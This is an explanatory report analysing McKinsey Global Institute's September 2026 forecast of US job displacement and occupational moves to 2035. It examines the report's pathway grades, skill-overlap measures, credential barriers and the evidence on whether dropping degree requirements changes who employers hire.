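# Policy and employer responses proposed in McKinsey's September 2026 report on the US workforce

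## What does the report predict, and what does it propose?

*Workforce in motion: Skills and pathways to future jobs in the United States* is an 82-page report on how AI and other automation could change US employment by 2035. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published it on 29 September 2026. María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin (who directs MGI), Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis wrote it. MGI dates from 1990 and, according to its report *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (2017), aims to give leaders in business, government and the social sector facts on which to base management and policy decisions.

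The authors expect the US to have more jobs in 2035 than it has now. Their concern is how workers will move from shrinking occupations into growing ones. "The next decade's challenge is mobility, not scarcity," they write, in a line quoted in Fortune by Gioino (2026), *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*. Their proposals therefore deal with hiring rules, licenses, and training and its cost.

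### The forecast for 2035

In the base case, automation reduces labor demand, meaning the number of workers employers need, by roughly 36 million full-time equivalents over the decade. Two half-time posts count as one full-time equivalent. Over the same period, growth in the AI industry and the wider economy creates demand for more than 40 million jobs. Press accounts put that figure at 41 million, which would mean a net gain of about 5 million jobs.

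Ramírez and colleagues base these estimates on four factors. First, automating work does not remove an equal amount of employment. Second, in what they call the "human economy," an aging population and rising living standards keep up demand for work that machines do badly, much of it in fields already short of workers. Third, the AI boom and the need to modernize infrastructure add jobs in construction and technology. Fourth, they expect AI to create occupations that nobody can yet imagine, as earlier general-purpose technologies (those that reshape many industries at once, such as electricity) did. This last factor is an extrapolation from history and can't be checked against actual jobs.

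Aging also reduces the number of people available to work, so the authors foresee more jobs in 2035 and fewer workers to fill them.

About 11 million workers, or 7 percent of current employees, might have to change occupation to find a new job. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how much it affects their demand for labor. A footnote describes the figures as model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not observed changes. This range matters for policy because a training system built for 6 million people would be far too small for 16 million.

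The model's figure of 11 million workers combines the effects of AI, other automation and "broader structural trends". *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on the same day as the report, attributed the whole figure to AI.

The number of workers, 11 million, is much smaller than the 36 million jobs because, according to the authors, much of the shift would take place within occupations. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 full-time jobs, automation removes work worth 20,000 of them, and rising demand adds work worth 25,000. The 20,000 would count toward the 36 million and the 25,000 toward the 41 million. Nobody would have to leave the occupation, although many people in it would end up doing different work. The 11 million are workers in occupations where the losses exceed the gains.

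McKinsey made a similar forecast in 2023. *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* (Confino, 2023) reported its estimate that by 2030, 12 million people would have to look for jobs in new fields and automation would take over 30 percent of work hours. The new forecast has nearly the same number of moves but a deadline five years later, which implies a slower yearly pace, although McKinsey now expects automation to take over a larger share of hours.

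### Why half of the hours is not half of the jobs

Estrada (2026) wrote in *McKinsey*, an edition of Fortune's newsletter for finance chiefs, that automation could take on more than half of US work hours over the next decade, but added that half the workforce would not disappear. The "At a glance" summary at the start of *Workforce in motion* gives the forecast in terms of jobs and workers and does not include a share of work hours.

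A very similar figure appears in an older MGI report, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Agents, robots, and us*, published in November, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimated that technology already demonstrated at the time could in theory automate activities that make up about 57 percent of US work hours. This measures technical potential, or what machines could do if every employer installed them everywhere. The authors stressed that it was not a forecast of job losses and that automation adoption, meaning actual use of the technology at work, might take decades. Adoption depends on much besides capability.

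Estrada's "could" makes it unclear which of the two the newer figure measures. A follow-up to *Workforce in motion* helps clarify this. The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, another research group at the firm, published it on 20 November 2026. According to Gioino's (2026) account of the follow-up, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, automation could reduce US work hours by an average of 21 percent by 2035. The follow-up also divides automated hours into displaced hours, for which employers need fewer people, and augmented hours, in which the technology supports a person who still does the job. The displaced share ranges from 36 percent of automated hours for Asian workers to 41 percent for Latino workers.

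These figures fit together if the 21 percent refers only to displaced hours. Dividing 21 by a displaced share of about 38 percent gives 55 percent of all hours automated, which matches "more than half". If 11 million workers are 7 percent of the workforce, the workforce is about 157 million, and 21 percent of that is 33 million, close to the 36 million jobs in the base case. If the 21 percent instead covered all automated hours, only about 8 percent of hours would be displaced, or about 12 million jobs, far below the base case. So the "more than half" in Fortune's account looks like a projection of adoption by 2035, whereas the 57 percent was a ceiling on what existing machines could do.

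The report predicts that automation will take over a little more than half of today's work hours by 2035. In about three-fifths of those hours, a person will keep working with the technology. The other two-fifths will reduce demand for labor, but growth elsewhere will more than offset that loss overall, though often in other occupations. The forecast depends on the split between displaced and augmented hours, and on automation taking over more than half of all hours within a decade. That pace is in tension with MGI's 2025 view that the change could take "decades."

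Automation is most likely to displace people from standardized tasks whose results are easy to check and where mistakes do little harm. McKinsey's example, in Gioino's November article, is answering a routine billing question, in contrast to adjusting a patient's dose of medication. Management and law are safer because they require judgment, coordination and accountability. Ramírez and colleagues compare this to the electronic spreadsheet, which from the late 1970s did in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation vanished, but accountants remained, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for employment data, expects their profession to grow faster than average over the next decade. The comparison shows how faster calculation can make judgment more valuable, but clerks are again the group most at risk in the present forecast.

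### Which jobs shrink and which grow

Most of the decline is in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. Office and administrative support faces the largest losses of any occupational group, and automation could take over about 80 percent of its hours. This share of hours again overstates the loss of jobs, for the reasons above.

Employment grows mainly in healthcare, construction and management. More than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the pay scale, while roughly 60 percent of growing employment could be in the highest-paid two-fifths. Lower-wage workers are therefore 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to need a new occupation, as Gioino reported in October.

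Some growing fields are still poor destinations, despite the averages. In a commentary on the findings, *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, Eric Kutcher, who chairs McKinsey in North America, and Catlin (2026) write that 92 percent of jobs in healthcare support, which includes home health aides, are in the bottom two quintiles. A dishwasher who trains for such work would enter a growing field but gain little. Location is another limit, since about 76 percent of growing jobs cannot be done remotely. Hospitals, construction sites and data centers need workers in person, and a displaced office worker may not live near one that is hiring.

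Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need a new occupation by 2035, according to the November follow-up. Automation takes over about the same share of each group's hours, but 40 percent of the automated hours are displaced for Black workers and 41 percent for Latino workers, compared with 37 percent for White workers. The gap comes from the jobs people hold. Physical work, which is increasingly at risk from robots, makes up 35 percent of Black workers' hours and 39 percent of Latino workers' hours, compared with 26 percent for White workers. Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand packer and packager jobs, 2.3 times their share of the workforce, and Black workers are overrepresented in each of the six occupations with the steepest projected declines.

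### Eleven million changes, 770,000 a year

Most accounts give a second number alongside the 11 million. Kutcher and Catlin write that an average of 770,000 workers a year would have to "cross occupational lines" over the next decade, 3.6 times the historical rate. That adds up to 7.7 million over ten years, not 11 million, and some coverage did not clearly distinguish the two figures. Estrada, for instance, described the 770,000 simply as workers who may need to change occupations.

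The two numbers count different moves. An occupation is a particular line of work, such as file clerk. An occupational group is one of the 23 broad categories into which the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts occupations; MGI leaves out the military one. A file clerk who becomes a medical secretary changes occupation but stays in the office and administrative support group, while a file clerk who becomes a nurse moves to another group. The 11 million figure includes both kinds of move, but the 770,000 a year includes only moves between groups. About 70 percent of those who change occupation would therefore have to change groups too, and the other 3.3 million would stay in the same group.

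The multiple of 3.6 implies a historical rate of around 214,000 such moves a year. The one recent precedent for the higher pace is the period around the pandemic, between 2019 and 2022, when about 788,000 workers a year made similar moves "without lasting damage", in Gioino's paraphrase of the report. That is some evidence that the American labor market can absorb moves at this speed, but it is limited. Three years at the pandemic rate make about 2.4 million moves, less than a third of what the forecast requires, and Kutcher and Catlin point out that the earlier surge soon passed, while this one would last at least a decade. Apart from that surge, Americans also move between employers less often than they did around 2000.

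Changing occupation is the harder part of the adjustment, but it would affect far fewer people than changes in tasks. More than 70 percent of workers could need what Ramírez and colleagues call "some level of reinvention", because new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time. In a workforce of 157 million, that is about 110 million people, ten times the number who would change occupation. The report defines reskilling as acquiring the skills to enter a different occupation or to do substantially different work in the same one, which covers many of these workers. It defines upskilling more narrowly, as developing more advanced skills in order to progress.

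### The proposals

Only about one in seven of the workers who must move could enter a growing job with little or no retraining. Missing skills explain part of the difficulty, and missing credentials explain much of the rest. MGI defines a credential as a degree, certificate, certification or license associated with entering or doing a job. About 85 percent of growing jobs require one.

Some credentials are required by law, while others are only preferred by employers. Ramírez and colleagues note in their glossary that companies can change their own preferences, but changing legal requirements typically takes a change of policy or regulation. Much of the division of labor between employers and states in the proposals comes from this distinction. Legal requirements account for 38 of the 85 percentage points, and employers' preferences for the other 47. Kutcher and Catlin conclude that "nearly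 half" of the credential problem is a hiring convention. If both figures are shares of all growing jobs, as their sum suggests, the proportion is actually 47 out of 85, or 55 percent, which would make their case stronger.

That commentary, published in Fortune on 11 October 2026, sets out the proposals actor by actor. One of its two writers directs MGI and co-wrote the report, so it is a good guide to what McKinsey wants, but it is an opinion article by two senior partners, in their own words. Two other accounts attribute recommendations directly to McKinsey's research. Estrada writes that MGI recommends looking beyond the money that AI saves and tracking what happens to employees. Neely (2026), in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, lists skills-based hiring, or choosing applicants by demonstrated ability instead of by degree or earlier job title. Neely, a technology adviser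 in Sydney, relied on a newsletter's summary, so this account is two steps removed from the report, though it agrees with the commentary.

| Actor | Proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Hire on demonstrated skills, drop degree screens that no law requires, use practical assessments, and build apprenticeships for existing workers | Commentary by Kutcher and Catlin; skills-based hiring also in Neely's second-hand summary |
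| Employers | Track moves into new roles, internal hiring and how workers fare, as well as cost savings | Journalist's summary by Estrada, who attributes it to MGI |
| States | Prune occupational licensing requirements, and make credentials modular and stackable, so that short qualifications add up to longer ones | Commentary by Kutcher and Catlin |
| Colleges and training agencies | Design programs backward from what growing occupations require, and publish what graduates earn | Commentary by Kutcher and Catlin |
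| Governments | Subsidize education, and offer tax incentives to people who retrain and tax breaks to companies | Commentary by Kutcher and Catlin |

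## How does the report judge whether a worker can reach a growing job?

Ramírez and colleagues pair occupations that are losing jobs with occupations that are gaining them. They call a possible move between the two a pathway and grade its difficulty. They use these grades to estimate how many transitioning workers (those who change occupation after demand for their present one falls) have a good route into growing work.

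### Four conditions and three grades

A pathway's grade depends on four conditions:

- Demand: whether employers need workers in the new occupation.
- Skill overlap: the share of the skills required in the new occupation that the worker already has.
- Pay: whether the worker can move without a loss of wages.
- Credentials: how long it takes to obtain any credential that the law requires for the new occupation.

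On a direct pathway, the worker needs little retraining and loses no income. A winding pathway requires more new skills or a pay cut. An unpaved pathway involves large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credential requirements. A barrier that is too large to overcome in practice can block any of these pathways.

The definitions of winding and unpaved pathways both include pay cuts, and the report's glossary has no numbers to separate them. Neely's post includes some numbers, taken from a newsletter called State of AI. In that version, a direct pathway means strong skill overlap, no pay cut and under six months of training, while a winding one means up to two years of retraining. The post also has the most detailed breakdown of workers: 14 percent have a direct pathway, 41 percent a winding one and 45 percent an unpaved one.

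The percentages are better supported than the time limits. Ramírez and colleagues write "one in seven" and "almost half", which are consistent with 14 and 45 percent, leaving 41 percent for the remaining group. Their summary and glossary contain no similar support for the limits of six months and two years, so these are best read as approximate. The time limits also can't be the whole definition, because a worker who has every skill for a new job but would earn less in it is on a winding pathway without needing any retraining.

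Of 11 million workers, about 1.5 million would have a direct pathway, 4.5 million a winding one and 5 million an unpaved one. If the proportions held across the forecast's range, between 2.7 million and 7.2 million people would have only an unpaved pathway.

According to the report, every transitioning worker has some route into growing work. This claim is weak because it includes unpaved routes. It also concerns occupations rather than vacancies, so if a hundred thousand clerks shared the same best destination, the grade alone would not show how many of them could find a job there.

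Gioino reported in November that about 10 percent of affected workers who earn less than $38,000 a year have a direct pathway, compared with almost 40 percent in the top wage bracket. The pay condition probably does not explain this gap, because almost any growing job can match a low wage, while fewer can match a high one. Skills and credentials are likelier explanations.

McKinsey's single grade combines whether a move is viable and whether it is desirable, two questions that the World Economic Forum judged separately in earlier work on job transitions. A pathway can be winding because the worker lacks skills, which training might fix, or because the new job pays less, which training would not. The published shares do not show how many workers are in each situation.

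### Three moves from the commentary

Kutcher and Catlin describe three possible moves in their Fortune commentary. They give most of the information needed to grade the moves, but do not grade them.

| Condition | Administrative assistant to project manager | Dishwasher to home health aide | Packager to production fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Growing | Growing | Likely to grow |
| Skill overlap | About 58 percent | About 20 percent | About 52 percent |
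| Pay | Substantial gain | Little room to gain | Meaningful gain |
| Credential required by law | None | Certificate, after about a month of instruction | None |
| Credential preferred by employers | Bachelor's degree and professional certification, in many postings | Nursing assistant credential, for many employers | None |

The packager's move is the easiest to judge. It meets the conditions on demand, pay and credentials, so the grade depends on skills. Packagers already lift, check quality and operate equipment such as forklifts. In fabrication they would also need mechanical assembly, drilling and fine motor skills, training on particular machines, and more advanced quality control. The pathway might count as direct under Neely's limits if an employer could teach all this in under six months, but otherwise it would be winding.

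The conditions conflict for the dishwasher, who lacks about four-fifths of the required skills, including assisting patients and assessing vital signs. That suggests an unpaved pathway. But certification takes only a month of instruction, well within the six-month limit, so the number of missing skills is evidently a poor guide to how long they take to learn. The pay condition requires only that wages do not fall, so a move from one low-paid job to another meets it, even though Kutcher and Catlin treat the low pay in healthcare support as a serious drawback.

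The administrative assistant has the highest overlap of the three. Assistants already plan, schedule, coordinate operations, document decisions and deal with stakeholders. They lack project-scheduling methods, process improvement, forecasting, quality management and business development, a gap that Kutcher and Catlin consider manageable. The larger obstacle is the degree and certification that many employers ask for, though no law requires them. Earning them can cost thousands of dollars and take several years. The pathway could be graded winding or even direct if those years are left out, but counting them brings the move to more than two years, which makes it unpaved.

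### Do employers' preferences affect the grade?

The report's glossary defines both "pathway" and "pathway quality" by the time needed to obtain legally required credentials. It doesn't mention credentials that employers merely prefer, which suggests that these don't affect whether a job counts as reachable.

Taken literally, these definitions have an odd consequence for McKinsey's proposals. If every company dropped its credential preferences, many jobs might open to people without degrees, but the split of 14, 41 and 45 percent would not change. A state that abolished a licensing requirement, however, could move some workers from a winding pathway to a direct one.

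Other passages suggest a broader meaning. The glossary describes barriers as "degrading the quality of a pathway or blocking it outright". The summary names credentials as the main barrier and cites the 85 percent of growing jobs that require one, a figure that includes employers' preferences. In the main text, the fourth condition is the time needed to acquire credentials, whether or not the law requires them. If this broader meaning is correct, a degree screen can turn a direct pathway into a winding one, and dropping the screen would improve the split.

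The narrower meaning seems more likely. "Legally required" appears in both formal definitions, and elsewhere the glossary draws a deliberate distinction between the two kinds of credential. Employers' preferences would then be an obstacle that the grade doesn't count. Some of the 14 percent with a direct pathway would still fail a degree screen, so the share who could move easily under present hiring rules would be smaller. The split would also be a poor measure of skills-based hiring, because any benefit would change who gets hired but not the grades.

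### What skill overlap measures

Skill overlap is a fraction:

overlap = required skills the worker already has ÷ all skills required in the new occupation

If a new occupation requires ten skills and the worker has four of them, the overlap is 40 percent. The overlap depends on the direction of the move. If the worker's old occupation requires only five skills, including those four, someone moving the opposite way would have an overlap of 80 percent.

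Kutcher and Catlin describe their three percentages differently. They write that the dishwasher has about 20 percent of the required skills, which matches the definition. But the 58 percent is the share of a project manager's work taken up by tasks that assistants already do, and the 52 percent is the share of the packager's own skills that would transfer. These could be different measures. If a packager has 25 skills, 13 of which transfer, and fabrication requires 40, then 52 percent of the packager's skills transfer, but the packager has only about 33 percent of the required skills. The differences may only be loose wording in an opinion article, but they are a reason not to rank the three moves by percentage.

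The report takes its classification of skills from Lightcast and ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of skills and occupations. Lightcast, formerly called Emsi, is a labor-market data company that holds data on job postings and career profiles. McKinsey had used such data before to study career moves, according to Lightcast's *Emsi data helps chart career pathways to high wage jobs*. Standard lists make it possible to compare far more moves than anyone could study one by one. McKinsey's November follow-up covered about 900 occupations, as reported in EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026). There are more than 800,000 possible moves among that many occupations, counting each direction separately.

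The drawback is that a list for an occupation describes a typical job, not a particular person. A British forecast of skill shortages had the same problem. The Industrial Strategy Council's *UK Skills Mismatch in 2030 (Technical Appendix)* explains that people may fill a role without being fully proficient in everything it requires, or may have other skills that their job doesn't use. Both points suggest that overlap can make a move look harder than it is. A dishwasher who has nursed an elderly parent knows some of a home health aide's work, but would get the same 20 percent overlap as any other dishwasher.

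Experience is also hard to capture in an occupational list, which describes an assistant in the first month the same way as one who has kept a department running for ten years. Work experience contributes 40 percent of the average American's lifetime earnings, according to MGI research cited in McKinsey's *How the US job landscape is changing and how to adapt*, and skills learned at work matter even more for people who start in low-wage jobs with few educational credentials.

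Other features of the skill lists can make a move look easier than it is. A simple share gives every skill the same weight, and the glossary mentions no adjustment for difficulty or importance. Many skills are also very general. Yee and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of the skills employers seek are used in both work that machines could automate and work that they could not. These general skills make many pairs of occupations look similar, but an employer may choose whom to hire based on the few specialized skills the occupations don't share.

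### Moves that workers have made

Researchers can also look for pathways in job histories. In 2019, McKinsey began using such histories to map the routes people had taken out of low-wage, declining jobs, as described in its *Understanding how American workers progress to higher-wage jobs*.

A larger collaboration followed during the recovery from the pandemic, when McKinsey worked with the Markle Foundation, the National Urban League and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta on *Unlocking experience-based job progressions for millions of workers*. They examined the job histories of 29 million people, more than four million of whom had no four-year degree. They looked for "credible precedent", meaning moves that enough people had already made from the same job to suggest that many others could follow. None of the four conditions in *Workforce in motion* covers precedent.

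Some of the moves they found were between very different kinds of work. About 11,000 customer-service representatives had gone into entry-level information technology roles, such as computer-user support, and there were roughly 7,000 moves from food service into business roles such as selling advertising or financial services. Experience with customers helped in both cases. The collaboration identified 77 "gateway" occupations, which pay better than low-wage jobs and have led to even better jobs. For 53 of them, interpersonal skills were what workers most often carried over from their earlier jobs. A skill list might understate the value of customer service to these workers by including it as one item among dozens.

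The pathway grade, as the glossary defines it, covers a single move and doesn't account for later moves through gateway jobs. In one of the collaboration's examples, a waiter becomes a training and development specialist and later a sales manager. A direct move from waiter to sales manager would presumably look much harder. Similarly, the dishwasher may gain little pay at first by becoming a home health aide, but that job could still lead to a better one. Interpersonal skills had helped home health aides, among other workers, move into gateways such as real estate sales and business operations.

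Job histories also have weaknesses. They show who succeeded but not how many tried, and some of those who succeeded had training or an internal promotion on the way. Eleven thousand moves is a small number in a data set of 29 million people. The histories also reflect past demand. Administrative jobs had long been a good step up for people without degrees, but the pandemic had made several of them poor prospects by 2021, and office support now faces the largest projected losses. Skill lists are more useful for judging moves that few people have needed to make before, but they don't replace job histories. A pathway with high skill overlap but almost no precedent would deserve some suspicion.

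Zawya's *New report quantifies how work experience adds value to human capital* describes an MGI study that combined the two approaches. MGI followed 4 million anonymized professional profiles from Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, comparing the skills required in each person's roles and tracing how each move affected earnings. This study also inferred skills from roles rather than testing the people in them, but it used real outcomes.

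Pay data from the gateway research raise a problem for the third condition. The median pay in job postings for sales and related workers was $45,696 a year regardless of education requirements, but $31,104 in postings open to people without a four-year degree. For building cleaners, the figures were $44,928 and $28,032. A model that relies on an occupation's overall pay could therefore predict a raise for a worker without a degree who would actually take a pay cut. This error would matter most for workers in low-wage jobs, and many of the transitioning workers are in such jobs.

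### Location

The four conditions also leave out location, although about 76 percent of growing jobs must be done on site. A pathway can therefore count as direct even if the job is several hundred miles away.

Work that people must do in person may still be available almost everywhere, so the 76 percent figure does not measure how many workers face this problem. Every town has residents who need home care, but far fewer have data centers. The urbanist Richard Florida, who took no part in McKinsey's research, told Gioino that manual work tends to spread almost everywhere, while cognitive work concentrates in big cities. If so, the dishwasher may find the new job closer to home than an administrative assistant in a small town would find a project manager's job, unless that job is one of the minority that allow remote work.

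More of rural workers' work is open to robots because physical tasks make up 34 percent of their hours, compared with 28 percent for urban workers, though the cost of equipment may slow adoption. Rural workers hold 28 percent of jobs as dishwashers and as postal mail carriers, according to EconoTimes.

Florida believes that people will move for opportunity, and cites newcomers drawn to Miami and Nashville by lower taxes. People who move to save on tax are probably better off than most of the workers in McKinsey's forecast. The gateway research, by contrast, treats relocation as difficult for many job seekers and counts it as an advantage that the leading gateway jobs exist across the country.

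To include location in the grades, Ramírez and colleagues would have to compare losses and openings within each local labor market. If a region lost 10,000 clerical jobs while the matching growth happened elsewhere, a calculation based on national demand would still give its clerks the same pathways as clerks in a booming city.

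## Would more displaced workers be hired if employers dropped degree and certificate requirements?

Employers' preferences are a barrier to 47 percent of growing jobs, while legal requirements are a barrier to 38 percent. The 47 percent counts a four-year degree and a short course equally, because Kutcher and Catlin include preferences for "a degree, certificate, or job title." An employer may also list a degree and still hire someone without one. But preferences also matter in some jobs with a legal requirement, because employers can ask for more than the law requires, as many do with home health aides.

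Kutcher and Catlin propose skills-based hiring, in which practical assessments would replace these degree screens so applicants such as the administrative assistant could show they can do the work. They write that such steps, along with apprenticeships for existing workers, cost less than hiring a credentialed outsider.

The proposal assumes that degree requirements exclude many people who could do the job. There is some support for this. Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues (2024) found in *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* that 49 percent of workers with a bachelor's degree are in occupations where at least 30 percent of the other workers have a high school diploma but no bachelor's degree. Evidently people can learn many of these jobs without four years of college.

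### Why employers ask for degrees

Sigelman, Fuller and Martin write in *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024) that employers came to treat a degree as a sign of persistence, basic skills and general ability. Economists call this signaling. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a qualification can be useful to employers even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get.

In Spence's example, one group of workers produces work worth 1 and another produces work worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1, but costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive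 workers gain by meeting it, so employers can tell the two groups apart by their education.

A requirement can also be wasteful. In the example, setting *y* at 1.9 sorts workers no better than setting it at 1.1, but costs the people who meet it almost twice as much. Something similar may have happened in the US, where the share of people with a degree rose from 8 percent in 1960 to 38 percent in 2022. Many employers added degree requirements to jobs whose tasks had not changed, which Sigelman and colleagues call "degree inflation". Heck and colleagues say a degree has become a less precise signal as more people hold one.

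The assumption that how hard it is to get a degree depends on ability is weak for displaced workers. It may be roughly true of 18-year-olds from similar families. For a 45-year-old clerk with rent to pay, the difficulty depends much more on circumstances, so an employer can infer little from the lack of a degree about how well the clerk would do the job.

### What would an assessment have to do?

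A replacement for the degree has to be affordable and harder for weak applicants to pass than for strong ones, and hiring managers have to trust it. A degree costs the employer very little because the applicant has already paid for it, while an assessment requires the employer to spend money and staff time on every candidate. Applicants can also use the same degree at different companies, but they may have to take a new test at each one. A test lasting an hour or two can't show persistence the way four years of study can, although a long work record might.

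Research on hiring gives qualified support to assessments. Psychologists measure a selection method's accuracy by its validity, the correlation between applicants' results and their later job performance, where 0 means the method is useless for predicting performance and 1 means it is perfect. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review of 85 years of research gave work-sample tests, in which applicants carry out part of the job, a validity of 0.54, the highest of the methods they compared. Years of education had a validity of only 0.10.

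Later work has lowered the first of those numbers. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had adjusted their estimates upward too much. They put the correlation with job performance at 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews. A correlation of 0.33 means that work-sample results account for about 11 percent of the differences in performance between workers. That helps an employer choose among many applicants, but the employer can still misjudge many of them.

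Work samples also put people who are changing occupation at a disadvantage because, as Schmidt and Hunter pointed out, they suit applicants who already know the job. An administrative assistant who has never used project-scheduling methods could do badly on a project manager's work sample, even if a few months of practice would be enough to learn them. Practical assessments therefore help most when a worker has the skills and lacks only a degree or certificate. If the worker still has to learn part of the job, an employer would need to test the ability to learn it, or train first and test afterward.

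### What happened when companies dropped the requirement

Sigelman and colleagues at the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and Harvard Business School tested whether dropping degree requirements changes who gets hired. They defined a role as one occupation at one employer, such as web developers at a particular bank, and identified about 770,000 roles at large firms from 316 million online job postings. Between 2014 and 2023, employers dropped a degree requirement from about 27,000 of these roles, roughly one in twelve of those that had originally asked for a bachelor's degree.

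To see who took the jobs, the researchers matched 11,332 of these roles to a database of 65 million career histories. Each role had at least a year of hiring on record both before and after the change. They also compared the roles with similar ones at similar firms. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

Employers had dropped the requirement from only 3.6 percent of all roles, so the gain of 3.5 percentage points in those roles was a gain of only about 0.13 points across the whole labor market. Sigelman and colleagues estimate that this meant 97,000 extra hires in 2023 out of 77 million, assuming that small employers behave like the large ones in the sample.

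McKinsey forecasts that 11 million workers will change occupation over a decade, an average of 1.1 million a year. Even if displaced workers had filled all 97,000 of those jobs, that would have covered less than a tenth of that yearly number. But the study counts anyone without a degree, including people who had never lost a job, and nobody in this literature seems to have followed displaced workers separately.

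The average hides large differences between firms, which Sigelman and colleagues sort into three groups:

- Leaders, 37 percent of firms, hired about 18 percent more workers without degrees into the roles concerned. They include Walmart, Apple and General Motors.
- In Name Only firms, 45 percent, changed their postings but showed no meaningful change in hiring. Bank of America, Amazon and Oracle are in this group.
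- Backsliders, 18 percent, hired more people without degrees at first and then returned to their old pattern. Nike, Uber and Delta Air Lines did this.

If every firm had changed as much as the leaders, the overall gain would have been more than four times as large. This estimate is the best evidence that McKinsey's proposal could work on a larger scale, but it may be too optimistic about the firms that changed in name only. Those firms already hired somewhat more people without degrees before they rewrote their postings. Sigelman and colleagues suggest that they may have largely used up the supply of suitable candidates. Some may also have rewritten their postings to match how they already hired.

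People without a degree who moved into a role that had once required one earned about 25 percent more, a difference of over $12,400 a year. The researchers estimated pay from salary sites and job postings, not payroll records. At the leading firms, 58 percent of these workers were still there after two years, compared with 48 percent of colleagues with degrees. Employers save money when people stay, but workers without degrees may stay longer partly because they have fewer other offers, so the retention figures don't prove that they were better matched to the job.

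A later study by the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, an organization that promotes skills-first hiring, also found a modest change, though in a different outcome. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) measured the share of hires at more than 1,000 major US employers who held a non-degree credential, such as a certificate in cloud computing. That share rose by 2 percentage points after firms dropped a degree requirement. Most firms had deleted the degree from the posting without asking for a certificate in its place.

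Non-degree credentials are an awkward solution to the problem McKinsey describes. A certificate that employers ask for but the law doesn't require is itself one of the preferences in the 47 percent, so a company that replaced its degree requirement with a certificate requirement would lower the barrier without removing it. Certificates are usually faster and cheaper to earn than degrees, but choosing one is risky. Americans can pick from over 1.1 million distinct credentials, and only about one in eight brings a meaningful gain in pay or career.

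### Why postings change faster than hiring

Surveys of employers suggest far more change than hiring records do. In a 2026 survey of 2,000 employers by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, 23 percent had removed degree requirements from some roles in the previous three years and another 20 percent were doing so (BestColleges, *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*). In an earlier series of surveys that Heck and colleagues used, about 77 percent of employers had removed requirements or begun to. Sigelman and colleagues found that the share of postings that asked for a degree fell by only 3.6 percent between 2014 and 2023, after adjusting for changes in the mix of occupations.

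LinkedIn found that paid listings on its platform for financial services jobs that didn't require a degree grew 354 percent faster than listings for those that did, Higher Ed Dive reported. But hires of people without degrees in that industry grew only 6 percent faster than hires of people with them. In technology, information and media, the two figures were 240 percent and 3 percent.

Part of the explanation is that the people who announce a policy rarely make the hiring decisions. An executive can have a requirement removed from a posting, but a manager then has to choose among the applicants, some of whom will have degrees. The vacancy is costing money, a wrong choice is a risk for the manager, and choosing a graduate is quick and easy to defend. In *Goodwill CEO says hiring managers are going behind their bosses backs*, Royle reports that the chief executive of Goodwill, the charity that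 runs thrift stores and job programs, has complained that managers quietly ignore skills-first policies.

Rao and colleagues describe several obstacles inside companies. Most applicant-tracking software has fields for degrees but none for a certificate's issuer or expiry date, so recruiters can't search for certificates. Managers distrust qualifications they don't know. Companies often still score interviews and set pay bands on the assumption that candidates have degrees, even after removing the requirement from the posting. Few companies check how workers hired without degrees perform, so skeptical managers never see evidence against requiring them.

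The firms that hire most consistently for non-degree credentials decide which credentials matter for which roles, adapt their software to record them, teach managers what they mean and work with colleges and training providers on course content. HubSpot, a marketing software company, for example, values certificates in the type of marketing it practices. After allowing for industry and occupation, firms in the top tenth are 11 percentage points more likely to hire people with non-degree credentials than firms in the bottom tenth.

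This evidence is weaker than it may look, because Rao and colleagues first identified firms with good results and then described what they do. No trial has shown that another company would get the same results by copying them. Merely asking for credentials has little effect, since they found no correlation between how often a firm requested them in postings and how often it hired people who held them. Sigelman and colleagues say more study is needed on why firms end up as leaders, backsliders or neither. Industry alone doesn't explain the difference, because many sectors appear in all three groups.

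Hiring also depends on how scarce workers are. Employers did much of their dropping of degree requirements when they were short of applicants, and the number of roles dropping the requirement peaked in 2022. The Hechinger Report's *No college degree no problem not so fast* warned that federal layoffs could put more graduates on the market and lead employers to require degrees again. McKinsey expects an aging population to keep workers scarce, which would help its proposal. But if AI displaces many graduates along with clerks, employers will have less reason to consider applicants without degrees.

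Employers still value degrees despite AI and the shift toward skills-based hiring, according to Lumina Foundation's *Employers still want the degree* (2026). Marken and Malek Ash's *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (2026) reported in December that AI has altered the criteria for entry-level hires at two in three employers, by their own account, but that they seem to value durable human skills as much as before.

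### State governments as employers

States are an important test because they rely on degrees more than companies do. About 63 percent of state and local government workers have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 percent in the private sector, according to the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity's *How State Governments Can Fight Degree Inflation* (2025). Teachers and other professionals account for part of this difference, but Heck and colleagues found that state governments employ a larger share of graduates even after adjusting for occupation.

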